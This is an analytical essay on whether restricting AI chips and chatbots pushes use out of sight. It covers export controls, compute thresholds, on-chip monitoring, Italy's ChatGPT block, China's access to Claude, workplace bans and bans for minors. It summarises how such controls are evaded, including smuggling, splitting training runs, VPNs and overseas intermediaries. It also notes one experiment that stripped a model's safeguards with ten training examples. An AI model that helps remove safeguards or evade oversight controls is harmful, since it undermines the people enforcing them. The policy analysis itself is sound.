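DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the bans on advanced chips and had never been money. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, an American think tank that supports strict controls, notes that executives at Alibaba and Tencent have also spoken publicly about chip shortages. These remarks are good evidence that the controls hurt these companies, but weaker evidence that the controls caused the efficient methods, because engineers with plenty of chips also want to get more out of them.

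The main reason for doubt is that AI was getting cheaper everywhere. Gomes cites Stanford's *AI Index*, which found that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold (about 19-fold a year) between November 2022 and October 2024, before DeepSeek released V3 or R1. Chips became only about 30 percent cheaper each year, so most of the drop came from smaller models, better software and competition. Several of DeepSeek's ideas also predated DeepSeek. Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts models years earlier, and Nvidia designed the H100 to handle 8-bit numbers.

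In September 2025, US government testers compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best to reach similar performance. If scarcity had made Chinese developers unusually efficient, their models should have been cheaper than American ones of the same quality. The agency had a political reason to favour American products, and prices depend partly on profit margins, but the result does not suggest that DeepSeek was ahead of the general trend.

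The controls probably steered DeepSeek toward particular solutions, such as the limit of four machines, and may have led to some improvements sooner, but they probably did not cause the overall gain in efficiency. A proper test would compare how quickly Chinese and other developers improved before and after October 2022. However, China had few comparable models before then, and developers copy each other's published methods, so the controls would affect both groups.

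More efficient training methods don't necessarily help China catch up. When DeepSeek publishes a way to halve the cost of training, an American company with ten times as many chips can use it too and keep its tenfold advantage. These methods matter more to a regulator who wants to keep everyone below a certain level of capability, because they reduce the number of chips needed to reach it.

### Reporting thresholds

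Other proposals would limit or monitor computing power regardless of the user's nationality. The simplest is a reporting threshold. Under the EU's AI Act, officials presume that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, and its developer must then assess and reduce that risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a threshold of 10^26.

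An H100 performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second during training, so 10,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach 10^25. A standard estimate of training is

operations = 6 × parameters used for each token × tokens of training text

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, using 37 billion parameters for each token. Training therefore took about 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24, operations, which is a third of the EU's threshold for presuming that a model poses systemic risk. V3 helped change the industry's expectations, but it would not have met that threshold, though the EU can also designate a model based on its capabilities.

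A fixed threshold gives developers a reason to build models just below it. Smaller models are usually less capable, so this could be harmless or even useful. But suppose that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that took 10^25 operations in 2024 would take about 1.1 × 10^24 in 2026, and models well below the threshold would have it. Officials can lower the threshold to keep up, but it would then cover many more companies.

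Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, notes that developers increasingly improve results by letting a finished model work longer on each question. The threshold may miss this kind of progress because it counts operations during training. It also misses small changes to an existing model. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, for less than 20 cents.

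### Controls built into chips

Governments could require chips to have built-in checks on how people use them, rather than rely on developers to report. Under one proposal, each chip would confirm its location. A trusted computer would send the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second, so a chip that replies within four thousandths can't be more than 400 kilometres away, and a chip registered in Malaysia would fail the test if it were in Beijing.

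A smuggler could disconnect the chip from the internet, so the chip could hold a licence that its owner must renew, and slow down if the licence expires. Other proposals would make chips keep a signed record of large training runs, so an inspector could check a developer's report without seeing the model. Gomes supports a design called FlexHEG, which puts a second processor inside a tamper-proof case to enforce such rules.

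These controls would mostly apply to new chips, a form of grandfathering. Old chips would become more valuable to anyone who wanted to avoid monitoring, and owners might keep them longer, as drivers do with old cars when new ones get more expensive. Foreign customers might also buy fewer American chips. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and shut-off features in the H20. Nvidia denied the features existed, but the suspicion gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from Huawei.

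Gomes argues that old chips are a temporary problem, because rules only have to cover new capacity as it is added. To test this, suppose the world has 100 units of computing power when controls begin, total capacity grows 2.5-fold a year, and a tenth of the remaining old chips fail or go out of use each year.

| Years after controls begin | Total capacity | Old chips still in use | Unmonitored share | Unmonitored share if 5 percent of new capacity also escapes |
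|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 250 | 90 | 36% | 39% |
| 2 | 625 | 81 | 13% | 17% |
| 3 | 1,563 | 73 | 5% | 9% |

The unmonitored share drops to 5 percent in three years, but this result depends heavily on growth. If total capacity grew by only 30 percent a year, the old chips would still make up a third of it after three years. If smugglers and manufacturers outside the scheme supply 5 percent of new capacity, the unmonitored share can never fall much below 5 percent.

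The old chips' share of the total is also not always the right measure. After three years, 73 of the original 100 units still work. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, those 73 units can do what would have taken 73 × 27 = 1,971 units at the start. Their share has become small, but they can train far more capable models than before. This matters little for keeping one country behind another, but a great deal for stopping anyone from building a dangerous model in secret.

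Gomes compares the transition with the Montreal Protocol, which also phased out old technology over many years. Scientists discovered illegal CFC-11 because the gas spread through the atmosphere, but unmonitored chips leave fewer traces, mainly their electricity use and heat. A small data centre also looks like many other buildings.

### Caps on training

A cap would prohibit training runs above a certain size, while a threshold only adds requirements for the developer. Developers could respond to a cap by training several smaller models, or by using more computing power when the model answers questions. They could also cheat by splitting one large run across many sites.

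Training a model across scattered sites is possible but inefficient, because the sites have to exchange results over connections much slower than those inside a data centre. A site with 760 H100s, about the limit in the new US rule on renting, would need just over a year to perform 10^25 operations. Thirteen such sites could do it in a month if they worked together perfectly, but would need longer in practice. The US rule covers this case by adding up the chips in all the data centres that share work over a network, so a company would have to hide the connection as well as the chips.

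A cap makes large runs slower and more expensive even for developers who evade it, but it also encourages them to use smaller sites that are harder to find. How much this matters depends on the level of the cap. A run that needs 100,000 chips would be difficult to hide however the developer divided it, but one that needs 1,000 might not be.

### Does restriction only push AI out of sight?

Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves AI use to places where nobody can monitor it, as people turn to smugglers, foreign suppliers outside Western rules, or open-weight models on their own computers. He would rather build safeguards into chips and let models spread widely, under an international body like the one for nuclear energy.

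The evidence clearly supports the weak form of this claim. Chips are smuggled on a large scale, and Chinese companies now rely more on chips that no American firm can influence. But Gomes mostly shows that people switch, without estimating how many, and his clearest example, the $160 million network, is little help in estimating the size of the effect. He also assumes that the use was easier to monitor before the restriction, which was only partly true for chips. When Nvidia sold chips legally to China, American officials knew roughly how many there were but not how they were used.

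The H200 is an awkward case for his argument because the United States did offer a supervised alternative, with licences, approved customers and security conditions, and Beijing blocked most of it. A supervised alternative helps only if people are willing to use it. His proposal has a similar weakness, because buyers would accept monitored chips only if they couldn't easily get unmonitored ones, and that would require export controls or something like them.

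Renting fits Gomes's argument better. It was a legal alternative that the United States could have supervised, for instance by making cloud companies identify their customers and report large training runs. ChinaTalk recommends such a rule partly because the government can't otherwise tell how well its controls work. Officials could use the new licensing system for this purpose by approving some applications on condition of monitoring. If they refuse nearly all applications, the result will test his prediction fairly directly.

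Supporters of the controls reject his standard of success. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls aim to limit China's access to advanced AI, and that chips are only the means. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the new rule's aim of making it harder for companies in restricted countries "to train advanced SI models". (SI is the government's abbreviation for super intelligence.) By this standard, the controls succeed when a company replaces Nvidia chips with slower Huawei ones. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes this argument, and predicts that the best American chips will be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by 2027, up from about five times.

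On this view, the offset is the share of the lost computing power that China replaced. Without controls, Chinese companies might have bought a fifth of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide, or 4 million. They legally bought 460,000, so on that assumption the controls reduced their legal purchases by about 3.5 million. Smuggled, rented and Chinese-made chips add up to about 2.4 million, which would be an offset of 67 percent if the controls caused all of it. But Chinese companies would have rented and made some chips even without controls. If the controls caused all of the smuggling and half of the renting and domestic production, the offset is 40 percent.

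The one-fifth share is an assumption, and a lower share would mean a larger offset. The count also overstates the performance of Chinese chips because it uses their rated top speed. The controls would backfire in this sense only if they left China with more computing power than it would otherwise have, which seems very unlikely for now. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips, and that this share had been falling.

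The controls could still fail in the longer run. Huawei's chip sales fund better chips, and if China no longer needed Nvidia, the United States would have nothing to withhold. Somala and Bye think this is some way off, and expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until at least 2030. If they are right, the controls give the United States several years, and their value depends on what governments and companies do with that time. If the United States also wants to agree with China on limits for dangerous AI, it may regret that so much of China's computing power is now hard to count.

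## Closing chatbots to a country, a workplace or minors

Chatbots are harder to restrict than chips because people can reach them from anywhere with an internet connection, while customs officers can stop a shipment of chips. Many people who lose access to a chatbot therefore keep using it covertly instead of looking for another. That happened in China and in many offices, and probably to some extent during Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023. These people don't move to older or cruder technology, but their use becomes harder to supervise.

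It is less clear what teenagers do when a company closes its chatbots to them. The closest case that has been measured is age checks on pornography sites, which led to fewer searches for the largest site that followed the rules and more for the largest one that didn't.

### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On March 31, 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop handling Italians' personal data, saying the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models. OpenAI cut off ChatGPT in Italy and restored it on April 28, after responding to the authority's concerns.

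Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy with those in Austria and France, where programmers kept ChatGPT. They reported that Italian output fell by around half for two working days and then recovered. The fall appeared in only one measure, the chance that a programmer with a listed employer or other organisation would publish a finished version of a program on a given day, which is normally about 2.4 percent. Total activity did not fall. *Generative AI Practices, Literacy, and Divides* (2025) still cites this early version of the paper for a significant drop in productivity.

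*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced an earlier, smaller study. It used difference-in-differences on more than 36,000 programmers, with Spain added to the comparison group, and covered the four working days before and after Italy blocked ChatGPT. It found no significant change in overall output, though Italians resolved fewer reported faults and requests. Less experienced programmers did slightly better without ChatGPT. Their chance of producing anything on a given day rose by 1.9 percentage points, from an average of about 23 percent, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes.

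One possible reason is that ChatGPT was often wrong. Kreitmeir and Raschky cite a test in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were incorrect, and readers missed the errors 39 percent of the time. Models have improved a lot since then, so losing one today could affect beginners very differently.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) disagree in *Beyond Code*. Starting with 88,022 people, they followed programmers in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before Italy's four-week block until four weeks after it. Output in Italy, counted as new projects, saved changes and pull requests, fell by 6.4 percent during the block, and by 15.2 percent among the quarter of users with the newest accounts.

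Bonabi and colleagues point out that Kreitmeir and Raschky's earlier study covered only a few days. That can't fully explain the disagreement, because Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates show the largest drop, 7.9 percent, in the first week, when the earlier study found no overall change. The two teams also chose different comparison countries and measured output differently. The block probably had a small effect on programmers as a whole, but whether it helped or hurt beginners is uncertain.

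Investors seem to have expected more damage. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that during the four-week block, Italian companies more exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent of their market value relative to less exposed companies. That is a large loss for such a short block, but it measures what investors feared, which may not be what happened.

### How Italians got round the block

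The simplest way back to ChatGPT was a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a user appear to be in another country. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) used data from other EU countries to estimate how many Italians would have searched for VPNs without the block. Actual searches were 52 points above this estimate on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and averaged 21 points above it over the week. The number of people using hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 percent. People looked for a way round the block, but these figures don't measure how many got back to ChatGPT.

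Others could switch to another AI tool. GitHub Copilot, which completes code as a programmer types, still worked in Italy, and so did Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model. Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that many people switched to Copilot. They reasoned that if people had, output should have fallen less in programming languages that Copilot fully supported. It fell by 5.2 percent in those languages and 8.5 percent in the others. Switching would produce a gap like this, but the gap is well within the margin of error, so the test doesn't show whether people switched.

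They also tried to exclude the effect of VPNs by looking only at the first week, assuming that few people would have set one up by then. That assumption is doubtful, since the rush of searches came on the first working day.

The block was meant to protect privacy, but it protected only people who stopped using the chatbot, because anyone who used a VPN still gave OpenAI the same data as before. The more lasting benefit was that OpenAI gave users more control over whether it could train on their conversations. Like California's freeway ban on Waymo, the block gave a supplier a strong reason to fix a problem quickly.

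### China and Chinese-owned companies

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, and the Chinese government blocks it. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether these barriers kept scientists there from using ChatGPT. They asked ChatGPT to polish thousands of summaries of older papers, then trained a program to tell the polished versions from the originals, partly by words that ChatGPT overused, such as "delve". They ran the program on preprints, papers that authors post online before journal review.

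By August 2023, about 12.6 percent of preprints showed signs of ChatGPT. Use was 7.7 percent higher in countries without legal access to it, and most of the papers from those countries came from China. A switch to Chinese chatbots does not by itself explain the gap, which appeared before Baidu opened Ernie Bot, the first major legal one, to the general public on August 31, 2023.

This doesn't mean that the restriction increased use, because Chinese scientists have more reason than British ones to want help with English. Bao and colleagues therefore compared Asian countries where English is not an official language, and use was still higher in the restricted ones. Even so, legal access might have raised use in China further. Scientists who publish in English are also probably better than most people at getting round a block.

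OpenAI began blocking more of the traffic it detected from China on July 9, 2024. This mainly affected companies and programmers who had connected their own software to its models. Chinese competitors, including Zhipu (now Z.ai), offered them free credit and help switching. Business customers could still get OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud service in China.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any company, wherever it operates, that is more than half owned by firms from China or another unsupported region. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions*, writes that Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly still reached Claude through overseas entities and cloud services. According to The News International's *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (2026), Anthropic had also accused entities linked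 to Alibaba of copying its models on a massive scale through distillation.

Anthropic increased its efforts to detect such users in July 2026, and an updated policy took effect on November 12. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that some people lost their accounts after using a Chinese passport for an identity check, while others said they could still use Claude.

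ByteDance makes its own AI models, so its staff had an in-house substitute. If they still found a way to use Claude, they presumably thought it was better for at least some work. A company that gives up and uses a weaker Chinese model has done what the rule's supporters wanted, as with Huawei's chips. But if it gets access through an intermediary, it keeps the better model, and Anthropic knows less about who is using it.

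Much of the move to Chinese models was under way before these rules. Ernie Bot had been open to the public for ten months when OpenAI tightened its block, and Alibaba and DeepSeek had published strong open-weight models well before Anthropic's 2025 rule. China also requires government approval for chatbots offered to the public, so a company building one for Chinese customers needed a domestic model anyway. The American rules probably mattered most to programmers and companies that used American models for their own work. Measuring that effect would require knowing which customers lost access and what they used next.

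### Forbidden chatbots at work

In 2023 Samsung banned its staff from using AI chatbots after discovering that employees had uploaded secret source code to one. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) uses this case to illustrate the risks of "shadow AI", the use of AI tools without an employer's approval.

The research company Gartner (2025) surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders and reported that 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using forbidden public AI tools. Gomes cites this survey to argue that restriction moves AI use out of sight. But the survey measures what security leaders believe, and it counts suspicion the same as proof. It could also count a company with 10,000 employees because of a single suspected user.

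Surveys of employees are better evidence, and they suggest that forbidden use is common. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people, cited in *Detecting Shadow AI*, 44 percent admitted to using AI in ways that broke their employer's rules, which may include putting the wrong data into a permitted tool. In a survey by the software company PagerDuty, described in TechRadar's *'Shadow AI becomes a massive enterprise liability'*, two in three office workers had used AI tools they knew their employer didn't allow. More than half had received informal warnings to stop.

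Bans can't explain all use of personal chatbots at work, because people also use their own when their employer provides one. In a Gartner survey of 12,004 employees and managers in early 2026, 88 percent of employees with access to company AI tools also used personal ones for work, according to Dynamic Business.

No published study seems to measure what staff did before and after a chatbot ban. The closest evidence is *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), which surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Only about 6 percent of employers prohibited chatbots. Where employers did nothing to promote chatbots, 41 percent of workers had used one at work and 7 percent used one every day, compared with 76 and 18 percent where employers encouraged their use.

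The 41 percent figure combines workplaces that banned chatbots with workplaces that allowed them or had no policy, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a ban. Employers may encourage chatbots where staff already like them, but the gap still suggests that an employer's attitude matters. Chicago Booth, the business school where Humlum works, reports that the pair's earlier research also pointed to employer policies as a barrier to use.

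As a rough illustration, suppose a ban reduced the share of workers who use chatbots from 76 to 41 percent, and all the remaining use was hidden. About 54 percent of the use (41/76) would continue, so the ban would increase leaks of confidential data only if hidden use was more than 1.9 times as likely as open use to cause one. For daily users, 39 percent of the use (7/18) would continue, and hidden use would have to be more than 2.6 times as likely to cause a leak.

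Hidden use may well be riskier, because an employer can't monitor a personal laptop or block uploads from it. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, describes three people who avoided AI on company devices but used it on their personal laptops. These workers had more to lose than most of their colleagues by giving up AI, since it helped them keep up with the pace of work. One manager admitted to ignoring the practice.

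IBM found that data breaches cost an average of $670,000 more at organisations with a lot of shadow AI, according to *Detecting Shadow AI*. This difference doesn't measure the cost of a ban, because organisations that control AI badly may have poor security in general.

Employers can also provide a chatbot under a contract that keeps company data out of training. Humlum and Vestergaard found that 61 percent of the Danish employers that encouraged chatbots had a company version. Gomes recommends this kind of supervised alternative. It probably keeps some work out of personal accounts, but judging by Gartner's 88 percent figure, many employees will use both the company version and a personal account.

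### The case for keeping minors off companion chatbots

Character.AI lets people talk with invented characters, including some that act as friends or romantic partners. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of talking with one. His mother sued the company that October. In 2025 the parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado who had died in 2023, also sued. The families alleged that the chatbots drew children into sexual conversations and did not get them help when they talked about suicide. Character.AI and Google, which had licensed Character.AI's technology, agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the deaths.

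In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended chats, but still let them create content such as stories and videos. Supporters of such limits argue that children are more likely than adults to treat a character as a real friend, and that a company can't reliably filter a conversation that goes on for months. An age limit can also protect children who have never used a companion chatbot and so have nothing to replace.

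Critics such as Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, argue that blocked teenagers will move to services with weaker protection. Large companies have reputations to protect and can expect lawsuits, while the operator of a small foreign app may ignore the rules. Teenagers can also run an open-weight model on a home computer without an age check.

Some substitutes may be safer, though. In August 2026 OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT for 13- to 17-year-olds. Slashdot's *OpenAI Faces Safety Scrutiny After Introducing 'ChatGPT For Teens'* (2026), citing the broadcaster CTV, says it has stronger protections around suicide, self-harm and romantic or sexual chats. (The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died in April 2025, have sued OpenAI over his conversations with the ordinary version.) But a teenager who wants a romantic companion is unlikely to settle for a chatbot that won't act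 as one.

By the break-even formula, the ban would leave total harm unchanged if half of the teenagers moved to apps that were twice as dangerous and the rest stopped or found something harmless. If more than half moved to the more dangerous apps, total harm would rise. This calculation leaves out minors who stayed on Character.AI by giving a false age.

Character.AI's ban on chats for minors allows a fairly good test of whether restrictions push people to substitutes, because adults could still chat. Researchers could compare 17-year-olds with 18-year-olds before and after November 2025. If use of other companion apps rose more among the 17-year-olds, the ban probably caused the difference. Researchers would need to get people's real ages from a source other than Character.AI.

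Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). Dupré (2026), in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt*, thought nobody who had followed the company for long would be surprised. A buyer won the platform at auction in early December. Character.AI says it won't transfer under-18s' accounts, so the teenagers who had stayed for the stories and videos may soon have to find a substitute too.

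### Age checks on pornography sites

Louisiana began requiring pornography sites to verify visitors' ages in January 2023. By January 2026, 25 American states had such laws, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026), and the Supreme Court had upheld one of them.

*Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), by David Lang and co-authors, compared Google searches in states that had passed an age-verification law with searches in states that had not, weighting the latter so that the two groups matched before the law. Three months later, searches for Pornhub, the largest site that complied, were 51 percent lower. Searches for XVideos, the largest that did not comply, were 48.1 percent higher, and searches for VPNs were 23.6 percent higher. In many states Pornhub had complied by blocking everyone, so adults lost access too.

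The 51 percent drop in searches for Pornhub and the 48 percent rise in searches for XVideos have different starting points, so their similar size doesn't mean that nearly everyone switched. Suppose that before the law, people in a state searched for Pornhub 100 times a day and XVideos 60 times. Pornhub would lose 51 searches and XVideos would gain 29, or 57 percent of the number Pornhub lost. If they had searched for XVideos only 20 times a day, it would gain about 10, or 19 percent.

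Searches are also a poor measure of how much pornography people watch. Someone who knows a site's address can type it in without searching. A person in Texas who uses a VPN may appear to be in another state or country, so Google may not count their searches in Texas, which makes use there seem to fall more than it did. Some people who search for a VPN never get one, while others search once and then use one every day.

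Google's figures also combine adults and minors, although the laws are meant to stop only minors. Adults may have switched because they didn't want to show identification, while many children gave up. The total would look the same if children had switched and many adults had given up.

Teenagers may respond differently to losing a chatbot than to losing a pornography site. One pornography site can easily replace another, but a teenager who leaves a chatbot character usually loses months of shared conversation. That loss may discourage some from looking for a replacement, while those most attached to a character may try hardest to recreate it elsewhere.
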